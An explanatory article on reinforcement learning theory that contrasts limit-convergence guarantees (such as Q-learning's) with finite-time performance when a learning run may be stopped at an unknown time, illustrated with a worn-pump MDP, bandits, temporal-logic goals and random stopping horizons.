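# Asymptotic convergence and finite-time performance in reinforcement learning when a run may be cut short

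## How a reinforcement learner improves, and what it means to stop it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward after each action, which is a number that scores the immediate result. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to build systems that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

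Many reinforcement-learning algorithms come with a proof that the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible as its experience grows without end. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore called this kind of guarantee "reassuring, but useless in practical terms" in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the best performance and stays there may be more useful than one that is sure to reach 100% eventually but learns slowly at the start. Early speed matters even more when nobody knows how long learning will last. If money runs out, a machine crashes or a supervisor ends the run, the agent has only what it has learned by then.

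### A pump that wears out

Suppose an agent is in charge of a factory pump that is in one of two states each morning, good or worn. The agent can run the pump or, if it is worn, spend the day repairing it.

| Pump today | Action | Reward | Pump tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | good with probability 3/4, worn with probability 1/4 |
| worn | run | 4 | worn |
| worn | repair | −2 | good |

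This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, random transitions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent has a choice only when the pump is worn, so there are only two fixed policies: always repair a worn pump, or never repair it.

To compare the policies, we add up the reward each can expect from now on, with later rewards weighted less according to the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.8, a reward tomorrow counts for 80% as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts for 64%. (Kaelbling and colleagues mention that γ can also be read as the probability of living another step.) This weighted sum is the value of a state under a policy. If the agent never repairs, a worn pump has a value of 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 20, and a good pump has a value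 of 35. If the agent always repairs, a worn pump has a value of 30 and a good pump 40. The last figure can be checked from the table: 10 + 0.8 × (3/4 × 40 + 1/4 × 30) = 40.

So repairing is right, even though it loses 2 that day while running the worn pump would bring in 4. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in value between the best policy and the one the agent uses. For an agent that starts with a good pump and never repairs, Δ = 40 − 35 = 5.

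### One Q-learning update

With the table in hand, the agent could calculate the best policy and would have nothing to learn. Reinforcement learning is for the case where it has to find out by acting. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent revises one of these estimates:

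new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The sum r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards it.

Suppose the agent has run the worn pump many times and seldom repaired it. Its estimates are 20 for running a worn pump, 35 for running a good one, and 10 for repairing, which is left over from a few early attempts. Now it tries a repair. The reward is −2 and the pump is good again, so the target is −2 + 0.8 × 35 = 26. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (26 − 10) = 11.6.

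The true value of repairing is 30, so the estimate is still far off. The target was also too low, because it rests on another estimate (35) that is below the correct 40. More importantly, the agent's behaviour has not changed, because 11.6 is less than 20 and running the worn pump still looks better. The agent needs ten repairs before the estimate climbs past 20, if the other two estimates hold steady. They will stay close to 20 and 35, since those are exactly the correct values for an agent that never repairs. But the agent will rarely repair while repairing looks worse. A common rule is to take the action that looks best nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. This agent would then repair on one worn day in twenty, and ten repairs would take about 200 worn days.

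The estimates improve throughout those 200 days, but the preferred policy does not. If someone stopped the agent on day 199, its policy would be as bad as it was on day one. Q-learning does converge to the correct values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks on a suitable schedule, but this guarantee applies only in the limit, as the number of updates goes to infinity.

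### Why the length of the run affects the first move

The random actions in the pump example are exploration, which means trying actions that look worse now but provide information. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current estimates. The tension between the two is easiest to see in the bandit, the simplest learning problem of this kind, which has one state and several actions whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, so the actions are called arms.

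Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.6, and a second arm has never been tried, so its reward probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On the last pull the known arm is better, since the untried one gives a reward half the time on average. With more pulls left, a success on the new arm would also help the agent choose later pulls. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to solve such problems exactly by working backwards from the final pull. By this method, the agent should stay with the known arm when three pulls are left (an expected total reward of 1.80, against 1.78 for trying the new arm first) and try the new arm when four are left (2.43 against 2.40).

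The margins are tiny, but the best first move differs between three pulls and four, so an agent that does not know which it has cannot know whether to explore. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the longer the game, the more harm it does to settle too early on a poor arm, and the more the agent should explore.

### Three lengths and a curve

Many tasks come in episodes, such as games or trips through a maze, and the environment resets after each one. For this setting, *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) formally defines the gap in the usual way, as Δₖ, the best policy's expected total reward in one episode minus that of the policy the agent uses in episode k.

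The episode length H is the number of steps in one episode. Dann and colleagues measure the run length T in episodes, so a full run has H × T steps. The stopping moment τ is the time at which learning is actually cut off, which the learner does not know in advance. If H is 100 and the plan is for 1,000 episodes, the full run would take 100,000 steps. A stop at step 37,250 would come halfway through episode 373.

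A learning curve plots performance against experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows one for a single agent in a small maze, trained with a close relative of Q-learning. The score is close to 1 when the agent reaches the goal quickly and close to 0 when it takes very long. The curve starts just under 0.2 because the agent stumbled on the goal in fewer than 200 steps. It then drops to effectively zero and stays there for a while, during one very long episode. By the end it hovers between 0.84 and 0.86, which corresponds to reaching the goal in a nearly optimal 15 to 17 steps.

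Two warnings from a maze experiment matter for anyone who might have to stop a run early. The experiment's 30 agents used the same algorithm in the same maze but differed widely, so an average curve can be a poor guide to the one run a person has. The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead, because runs are usually stopped after some number of steps or seconds, while a plot may count episodes. On such a plot, an agent that spends 9,999 steps mapping the maze in its first episode may look like a fast learner compared with one that found the goal in 100 steps.

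### What gets cut off

People use the word "stop" for several events that have little in common.

One kind of stop is the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes termination, where the state reached ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. The distinction changes what the agent learns. If the episode in the pump example terminates right after the repair, no further reward is possible, so the target is −2 and the estimate falls from 10 to 8.8. If the episode is truncated there, the pump could have gone on working, so the target stays at 26 and the estimate rises to 11.6. An agent that treats a time limit as a termination will therefore learn that repairs aren't worth making.

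Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the agent may cross the line on a course that would wreck the car a second later. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race went on, which gives up some reward within the race but is safer. Which treatment is right depends on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that when the fixed period is part of the task, the agent needs to observe how much time remains, since the same position can call for different actions early and late. A limit that is only there to make training convenient is not part of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies episodes that are ended from outside, such as when a person interrupts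 a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable.

In all of these cases the agent keeps what it has learned and begins another episode. But when the learning run itself is cut short, at τ, the agent makes no further updates. This is the cut that matters for convergence proofs, because they concern experience that accumulates over the whole run.

A third kind of cut interrupts a language model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can demand the answer early. The stop limits how much computation goes into one question and leaves the trained policy unchanged. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, measure how accuracy varies with how much of its reasoning the model had completed when a user or the environment cut it off, "often unpredictably". *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning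 via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) builds such cutoffs into training by drawing the thinking budget at random.

Language-model training can also merge two of these cuts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each response is one episode and that the model's own policy determines its length. A hard limit on length therefore ends the episode and the deliberation together. ThinkPrune, a method the paper describes, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds the limit, in effect treating running out of time as failure.

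### What a stop puts at stake

When a learning run ends, its owner may care about the reward the agent collected during the run or the quality of the policy it learned. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the wrong treatment is a serious loss, so results during learning matter. A cosmetics firm testing formulas for a cream cares about the product it eventually sells, and testing a poor formula does it no more harm than testing a good one.

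In their model of the second situation, the game can end unpredictably. In each round the agent pulls an arm, sees the reward and recommends an arm. Then the environment may send a signal that ends the game. The score is the expected loss from using the recommended arm instead of the best one. The alternative score is regret, the sum of the losses on all the arms the agent pulled.

One might hope that an agent good at one would be good at the other. To some extent it is: recommending each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls makes the expected loss of the recommendation equal to the average regret per round. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two aims also pull against each other. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected regret over n rounds below a constant times f(n), for any set of arms that pay 0 or 1. Then, for any three or more such arms with different payout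 probabilities, none of them certain to pay, some ordering of the arms leaves the recommendation with an expected loss of at least

(d/2) × e^(−D × f(n)),

where d is the margin between the best arm and the runner-up and D is a constant. The smaller f(n) is, the larger this floor. The intuition is that low regret means rarely pulling arms that look bad, and an agent that rarely pulls them is slow to discover that one of them was good and merely unlucky.

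For the best regret-minimising algorithms, f(n) is the logarithm of n, so the loss of the recommendation can shrink no faster than a power of n. Pulling all the arms equally often is terrible for regret but makes this loss shrink exponentially, so it gives better recommendations when n is large enough. Bubeck and colleagues also find, in theory and in simulations, that algorithms built for low regret can give the better recommendation when n is small or moderate. If a run is stopped early, the method with the better rate in the limit may therefore give the worse recommendation.

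### The question in one sentence

We write Δ_t for the gap after t steps. A limit guarantee means that for every accuracy ε > 0 there is a time N such that Δ_t ≤ ε for all t ≥ N. The user chooses ε and learns that such an N exists, but not how large it is.

A person facing a stop has the opposite problem, because the time is fixed and the accuracy is unknown. For every moment τ at which the run might end, they need the smallest ε for which they can be confident in advance that the gap at τ is at most ε. The limit guarantee doesn't provide this bound, since a pump agent satisfies it whether it discovers repair after 200 worn days or 200 million.

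## What a proof of convergence promises

The best-known convergence guarantee in reinforcement learning is for Q-learning, the rule the pump agent used to revise its estimates. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) gave the full version of a proof that Watkins had outlined three years earlier.

### The theorem

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The agent keeps a table with a separate estimate for every pair of state and action, and the starting estimates can be anything. Two conditions must hold for every pair:

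- The agent tries the pair infinitely often.
- The step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … that it uses on successive tries of the pair add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

Every estimate then converges to its true value with probability 1. Exceptions are conceivable, such as a run in which a pump never wears out despite a one-in-four chance each day, but together they have probability zero.

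This result is about estimates, but behaviour is what matters when a run ends. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that the policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate also becomes optimal in the limit. In the pump example, repairing a worn pump has a true value of 30, and running it for one more day before repairing it has a true value of 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 28. Once both estimates stay less than 1 away from their true values, repairing always has the higher estimate. The preferred policy is therefore exactly right from some day onward, but the theorem can't be used to work out which day.

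### Why it holds

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of the agent's experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size. The newest card is on top of the deck, and the bottom card holds the starting estimates. To take an action in some state, a player searches down the deck for the first card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching further down. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate for that state and action, and the game ends.

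The agent's estimates always equal the values of playing this card game as well as possible. For example, the pump agent's repair in the previous section had a target of 26, an old estimate of 10 and a step size of 0.1. In the card game, the player replays that repair with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls back on the older cards, so the value is 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.6, the same figure the update rule gave.

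The rest of the proof shows that the game comes to match the real environment as the deck grows. Trying every pair endlessly supplies enough cards for each, and the conditions on the step sizes make good and bad luck average out. The bottom card stops mattering because a player who starts high in a tall deck takes many steps to reach it, and by then discounting has made the remaining reward negligible. If someone stops the agent early, its estimates are optimal for the game played with the deck collected so far, which may bear little resemblance to the real environment when the deck is thin.

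*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) uses a different argument. Suppose the worst estimate in the table is off by 5. A target is a reward plus γ times another estimate, so with γ = 0.8 the average target is off by at most 4. On average, updates therefore move the estimates towards values less wrong than the worst one in the table, and the shrinking steps smooth out the randomness. In the pump agent's repair, for example, the estimate for a good pump was 5 too low, so the target was 4 too low.

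### What each condition costs

To try every action infinitely often, an agent must keep trying actions that look bad, including those that really are bad. An agent that acts at random one time in ten will still leave a worn pump unrepaired on one in twenty of the days when the pump is worn, even after it has nothing left to learn. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that the condition is strong, but argue that no method could rely on a weaker one when transitions and rewards are random.

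Singh and colleagues describe how behaviour can converge too, if exploration fades without ever ending. For example, the agent can act at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops exploring. But the sum grows so slowly that, even with c just below 1, about 270 million worn days would pass before the pump agent could expect to have made the ten repairs it needs.

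The step sizes must add up to infinity because otherwise the agent may never fully correct a bad starting estimate. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove half of the original error. If the estimate for repairing started at 10 and every target were the correct value, 30, the estimate would converge to 20 instead.

The step sizes must also shrink, or random outcomes will keep moving the estimates. With a constant step size of 0.1, a correct estimate of 40 for running a good pump rises to 40.2 after a day when the pump survives and drops to 39.4 after a day when it wears out, no matter how long the agent has been learning. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both requirements.

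Shrinking step sizes make an agent learn slowly late in a run. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges. The proof uses the same step size for every state-action pair, 1/(t + 2)^ν at time t with ν between 2/3 and 1, because practitioners rarely keep a separate count for each pair. With ν = 0.8, the step size after a million steps is about 0.000016. An agent that made its next repair at that point would raise its estimate from 10 to about 10.00025. For a short run, a constant step size may well be better, even though the theorem doesn't cover it.

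Singh and colleagues also assume that every state is reachable from every other, because an agent can try everything infinitely often only if it can always come back. The assumption fails for a robot that can fall down the stairs and break. An agent that keeps trying everything in such an environment may be destroyed before it has learned much.

### A learner that wastes a billion steps

A learner that acts at random for its first billion steps, discards everything it saw and then starts Q-learning has the same limit guarantee as one that uses Q-learning from the start. At one step per second, the random steps would take almost 32 years. The guarantee is the same because the theorem allows any starting estimates, so it applies from step 1,000,000,001 just as it would have applied from step 1.

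For any stopping moment τ, however late, we can construct a learner that has a valid limit guarantee but has learned nothing by τ. Changing the first τ terms of a sequence doesn't change its limit, so a guarantee about the limit cannot constrain those terms. The only remaining bound on the gap at τ is the one that holds for every policy. In the pump example, rewards lie between −2 and 10, so no policy can have a gap larger than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60.

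A variant of the delayed learner also acts at random for a billion steps, but keeps its data and updates its estimates throughout. Random action meets Q-learning's exploration condition, as Singh and colleagues point out, so the variant's estimates may be excellent long before the billion steps are over. If it were stopped then, it could have a good policy despite having collected little reward. The learner that discards its data would have neither a good policy nor much reward, but the limit guarantee is the same for both.

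Nobody would build a delayed learner on purpose, but the pump agent that explores with probability c/n comes close to being one, and its guarantee doesn't show this. The proof of a guarantee can contain more information than the guarantee itself. For example, Zhang notes that the main inequality in the computer-checked proof would also yield rates of convergence with little extra work.

### 99% soon or 100% eventually

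Kaelbling, Littman and Moore preferred a learner that soon levels off at 99% of the best performance. Such a learner can stay ahead of one that is guaranteed to converge to the best performance for a long time. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 per step. A plateau learner earns 0.99 per step almost from the start and never improves. A slow learner earns 1 − 1000/(1000 + t) at step t, which approaches 1. The slow learner's policy becomes the better of the two after 99,000 steps, and its total reward catches up after about 647,000. If the run ends before step 99,000, the plateau learner has both the better policy and the higher total reward.

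The obvious alternatives to a limit guarantee also have problems. Kaelbling and colleagues consider the speed of convergence to optimal behaviour an ill-defined measure, because learners usually get there only in the limit. Measuring the speed of convergence to nearly optimal behaviour requires deciding how near is near enough. Performance after a given time can be measured only if someone chooses the time, which they can't do when the run may stop unpredictably.

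Even the meaning of "optimal" depends on when the end comes. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an environment in which the agent makes a single choice among three actions at the start. Each action leads to a stream of rewards that begins after a delay:

| Reward stream | Total over five steps | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step, from step 3 | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
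| 10 per step, from step 6 | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| 11 per step, from step 7 | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

A different action is best under each criterion. Over five steps, only the stream of 2s gives any reward. With discounting, the stream of 10s is worth slightly more than the stream of 11s because it starts one step earlier. The stream of 11s has the highest long-run average.

The best choice depends on when the run stops. The stream of 2s is best if the run stops at step 3, 4 or 5, and the stream of 10s is best from step 6 to step 15. The 10s and the 11s are tied at 110 at step 16, and the 11s are ahead from step 17 onwards. An algorithm proven to converge to the best long-run average would learn to choose the 11s, and its owner would get nothing if the run stopped within six steps of that choice.

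### Why an endless average ignores the beginning

The long-run average is the limit of the total reward over h steps divided by h, as h goes to infinity. The rewards from any fixed number of early steps add a fixed amount to the total, so their contribution to the average shrinks to zero as h grows. An agent that earns 0 for a billion steps and 11 per step from then on has an average of 0 after a billion steps and 9.9 after ten billion. Its long-run average is 11, the same as if it had earned 11 from the first step.

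Kaelbling and colleagues mention a refinement called bias optimality, which uses the extra reward from the initial phase only to break ties between policies with the same long-run average. An agent that earns 10.99 per step from the start therefore still ranks below one that earns nothing for a billion steps and 11 per step after that.

Discounting puts most of the weight on early rewards within each decision, but it does not solve the problem. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives much more weight to the next ten steps than to the ten after that, and the discounting starts afresh at every step. The Q-learning theorem concerns an agent that eventually learns to discount future rewards correctly in its decisions, and it includes no penalty for the time this learning takes.

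### What the limit rules out

A proof of convergence is still useful because it rules out learners that settle on a wrong answer and stay there. If the pump agent always took the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates were 20 for running a worn pump and 10 for repairing it, it would never repair again, however long the run. Someone deciding whether to pay for a longer run needs to know that more experience can in principle correct a mistake.

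How an agent stores its estimates can cause similar problems. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly unless the agent uses a table with one entry per state-action pair. Published proofs can also have gaps. Zhang lists several peer-reviewed convergence results in reinforcement learning that did, including one whose authors later issued a correction because a major result was wrong.

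But a method can work well without a convergence guarantee. Singh and colleagues point out that some of the most impressive systems of the 1990s, including the best backgammon program of the time, used purely greedy learning, which does not in general converge to the best policy.

### Goals for which no finite sample is enough

For some goals, a limit guarantee is the strongest possible without prior knowledge of the environment. Researchers often write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Its operators, such as "eventually" and "always", can express goals like "eventually reach the charging station" or "always keep the pole upright". The agent's score is its probability of meeting the goal.

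Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show what goes wrong using two environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions, and either action nearly always leaves it there. With a small probability p, one action leads to the target and the other to an inescapable trap. The environments differ only in which action leads to the target. The best policy is to repeat that action until it works, which succeeds with probability 1, while repeating the other action succeeds with probability 0.

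An agent that has never seen a transition out of the waiting state cannot know which environment it is in. After N tries, the probability that it has seen one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. Otherwise it has to guess, and in at least one of the two environments its guess will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure below δ in both, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

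tries. For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,600 tries if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be as small as we like and the agent doesn't know it, no fixed number of tries is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every temporal-logic formula whose truth can depend on unlimited future steps. Finite-sample guarantees are possible only for formulas whose truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "stay upright for 100 steps". They also ran existing algorithms on the two environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but the rise came later for smaller p. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell which of these curves applies to a run.

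Discounting avoids the problem because it makes very slow successes almost worthless. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, with γ = 0.99 and p equal to one in a million. The right action is worth only about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost nothing.

Maximising a discounted reward can lead to a different action than maximising the probability of eventually reaching a target. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no discounted reward gives the right answer for all transition probabilities. Suppose one action reaches the target immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails forever, while another is certain to reach it after a very long wait. The second action is better for eventually reaching the target, but for any discounted reward, the first scores higher if the wait is long enough.

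Prior knowledge of the environment makes finite-sample guarantees possible again. Suppose the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If it takes an action 459 times and never sees a particular transition, it can conclude that the transition doesn't exist, because the chance of missing one that did would be less than 1%. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews several methods that rely on knowing, for example, the smallest transition probability or which transitions are possible.

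Learning can still take many samples even when the smallest transition probability is known. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) takes this probability as an input, but its analysis has to allow for states whose chance of being reached is only that probability raised to the power of the number of states. If the smallest probability is 0.1 and there are ten states, that chance is one in ten billion.

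### Guessing the unknown number and tightening the guess

If an agent doesn't know the smallest transition probability, it can guess, and keep lowering the guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for reaching a target state. In stage k, the agent assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2^k. It runs enough simulations that, if the assumption is right, its policy will be within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. At each new stage, the assumed minimum, the margin of error and the allowed probability of failure all halve.

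Suppose the true smallest transition probability is 0.01. The early guesses are too high, and the policies from those stages have no guarantee. From stage 7 on, the guess is 1/128 or lower, so the assumption is correct, although the agent doesn't detect this.

Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a smallest margin between the best value and the next best. If this margin is 0.001, then from stage 10 onward the allowed error of 1/2^k is smaller than the margin, and any of these policies that meets the stage's target is exactly optimal.

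A stage can still fail through bad luck. From stage 10 onwards, the chances of this add up to at most 1/1024 + 1/2048 + … = 1/512. Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, and every policy after the last failure is optimal. This is stronger than an ordinary limit guarantee, which only requires the gap to approach zero. If the chance of failure at stage k were 1/k instead, the sum would be infinite, and independent failures would keep occurring forever.

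A proof that mistakes eventually end still doesn't help someone who has to stop at an unknown time. The stage at which they end depends on the smallest transition probability and on the margin between policies, and the agent knows neither. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the margin, but it is tiny. For an environment with four states, two actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/4, the bound is 1/2^56, so it ensures optimal policies only from stage 56.

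The algorithm did much better than this in practice. Palasamudram and colleagues tested an implementation with some practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The policy's quality typically stopped changing at stage 2. The agent also computes upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability of success. On one benchmark, these bounds did not begin to converge until around stage 16, long after the policy had become optimal, so an agent stopped at stage 5 would have had an optimal policy but could not have shown that it was optimal.

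Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, apply the same idea to goals that require the agent to keep returning to a region forever. Their algorithm needs an upper limit B on the settling time, the average time the process takes to fall into its permanent pattern. Given B, a target accuracy ε and a lower limit p on certain transition probabilities, it needs on the order of 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair, ignoring logarithmic factors.

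They also prove that the 1/p term is unavoidable, using an example in which every policy settles within two steps. One action leads permanently to the target region with probability 1/2, and another can get there only through a transition of probability β. The best possible score is 1/2 if β is zero, but 1 if β is positive, however small, because the agent can repeat the second action until it works. Knowing that the process settles quickly does not help distinguish the two cases.

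When B is unknown, Wagner and colleagues use a guess that grows with the data. After N samples per pair, the agent assumes that B is at most N^(1/4) and aims for an accuracy of N^(−1/4). Once the guess is high enough, the chances of failure shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the policies' scores converge to the best possible score with probability 1. With 10,000 samples per pair, the agent assumes a settling time of at most 10 steps and aims for an accuracy of 0.1. If the true settling time is 1,000 steps, the assumption becomes correct only after a trillion samples per pair.

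## Stops that come by chance, from an overseer or from the learner itself

The possible causes of a stop may be known even when its timing is not. A power cut happens regardless of how well the agent is doing. A supervisor who stops a run is usually reacting to something the agent did, and an agent that drives off a cliff ends the run itself. The mathematics is simplest for the power cut, because the agent's choices don't affect the stopping time τ.

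### Weighting each reward by the chance of still running

Suppose τ is random and nothing the agent does can change it. The reward at step t counts only if the run gets that far. We can therefore write the total as a sum over all steps, with each reward multiplied by 1 if τ ≥ t and by 0 otherwise. Taking the average turns each of these ones and zeros into a probability:

expected total = P(τ ≥ 1) × E[r₁] + P(τ ≥ 2) × E[r₂] + P(τ ≥ 3) × E[r₃] + …

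If the run has the same probability p of ending after every step, then P(τ ≥ t) = (1 − p)^(t−1), which is the weight that ordinary discounting with γ = 1 − p gives to the reward at step t. Maximising discounted reward over an endless future is therefore the same as maximising the undiscounted total over a run with a constant risk of ending. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves this equivalence and traces it to a book from 1970.

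We can read the pump example's γ = 0.8 as a 20% chance each day that the factory closes that night. The factory then stays open for five days on average, and a worn pump that earns 4 a day brings in 5 × 4 = 20, the value we found earlier by discounting. Solving the same equations for other values of γ shows that repairing pays only while γ is above 4/7. If the daily risk of closure is more than 3/7, or about 43%, the owner should keep running the worn pump.

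Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only for averages. One factory in five closes after the first day, when its worn pump has earned 4, not the average of 20.

### A fast learner and a slow one

Suppose learner A earns 0.9 per step from the start and never improves, while learner B earns nothing for 200 steps and 1 per step after that. Only B converges to the best possible behaviour, so B is the better learner if we judge by behaviour in the limit. B's total equals A's at step 2,000, when both have earned 1,800, and is higher from then on.

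With a constant risk p of stopping after each step, A's expected total is 0.9/p. B's is (1 − p)^200/p, because B earns nothing unless the run continues past the first 200 steps.

| Risk of ending after each step | Average run length | A's expected total | B's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | about 13 |
| about 0.053% | about 1,900 | about 1,700 | about 1,700 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9,000 | about 9,800 |

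Which learner is better depends on the risk of a stop, which is not part of either learner's convergence proof. At the break-even risk, about 65% of runs end before step 2,000 with A ahead, but B makes up for this in the long runs, where its lead can grow large.

Total reward and the quality of the final policy can favour different learners here too. If the run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, A has the higher total (900 against 800) but B has the better final policy. If the run instead has a constant risk p of ending at each step, the two measures always rank the learners the same way on average, but only because the risk is constant. The chance that the run ends at step t is p times the chance that it reaches step t, so the expected reward at the last step is p times the expected total. With a 1% risk, this is 0.9 for A and 0.13 for B.

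### Risks that change over time

Real risks often change, or appear to. Suppose an engineer thinks a new computer is equally likely to be flaky, with a 1% risk of crashing at each step, or solid, with a 0.01% risk. Averaging the two cases gives A an expected total of about 4,500 and B about 4,900. B's total is higher because the long runs on a solid machine contribute most of the average.

Each step without a crash also makes it more likely that the machine is solid. The risk of a crash is about 0.5% at the first step, but after 500 steps without one, the machine is probably solid and the risk has fallen to about 0.017%. The weights on future rewards therefore fall quickly at first and slowly later, and no single discount factor can reproduce them.

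*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) shows how an agent should learn in such cases. In its model, each episode's length is drawn from a distribution with a finite average, and the agent doesn't know how long the current episode will last. The reward at step h is again weighted by the probability that the episode reaches that step.

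When the risk of a stop changes over time, the best action can depend on how much time has passed. Suppose the risk that the factory closes is 50% tonight but 20% on every later night. Repairing a worn pump today is worth −2 + 0.5 × 40 = 18. Running it today and repairing it tomorrow is worth 4 + 0.5 × 30 = 19. The agent should therefore wait a day, even though the pump will be in the same condition tomorrow.

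Mandal and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm, UCB-VI, to handle this. UCB-VI assumes that every episode has the same known length. It plans backwards from the last step and adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The new version makes three changes:

- At step h it multiplies the value of the future by the probability of surviving one more step, given that the episode has already lasted h steps.
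- It has no last step to plan back from, so it picks a cutoff beyond which the expected number of remaining steps is negligible. For a million episodes with a 5% risk per step, the cutoff is at about step 270.
- It keeps a separate table of values for each step up to the cutoff.

With a constant risk, the regret over T episodes grows in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the agent needs 100 times as many episodes to cut its average regret per episode to a tenth. The bound is weaker if very long episodes are more common. When the probability of lasting h steps is 1/h², regret can grow as T^(2/3), and the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many episodes. If the agent also has to estimate the distribution of episode lengths, the bound for this case rises to T^(3/4), and the reduction takes 10,000 times as many. For a constant risk, estimating the distribution increases the bound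 only by logarithmic factors.

These bounds compare the agent with a policy that knows the distribution of episode lengths but not the length of any particular episode. Mandal and colleagues also state a lemma that would extend the bounds to a policy that knows each length beforehand, but the lemma can't hold in general. If an episode with the three reward streams from the previous section is equally likely to last five or six steps, an agent that knows the length earns 6 or 10, an average of 8. Without that knowledge, the best choice is the stream of 2s, which earns 6 or 8, an average of 7. An agent that doesn't know the length therefore falls short by an average of at least 1 per episode, however much it learns.

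Planning for the average episode length fails when long episodes are common, and it can fail even when they aren't. Mandal and colleagues ran 100 episodes of a small taxi simulation in which each step had a 5% chance of ending the episode, so the average length was 20 steps. Versions of UCB-VI that assumed lengths of 10, 20 or 30 all had higher regret than the adapted algorithm. For some of the other length distributions, including those with many long episodes, the adapted algorithm only matched the best version of UCB-VI.

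An agent can learn the distribution of episode lengths because it sees many episodes end. The learning run ends only once, so it provides no data for estimating the distribution of its stopping time τ. That distribution has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of how long earlier runs on the same machine lasted.

### When behaviour changes how long the run lasts

In many tasks, unlike the cases so far, the agent influences when the stop comes. For example, an episode may end as soon as a robot reaches its target. Ribera Borrell and colleagues study how this affects policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected total reward.

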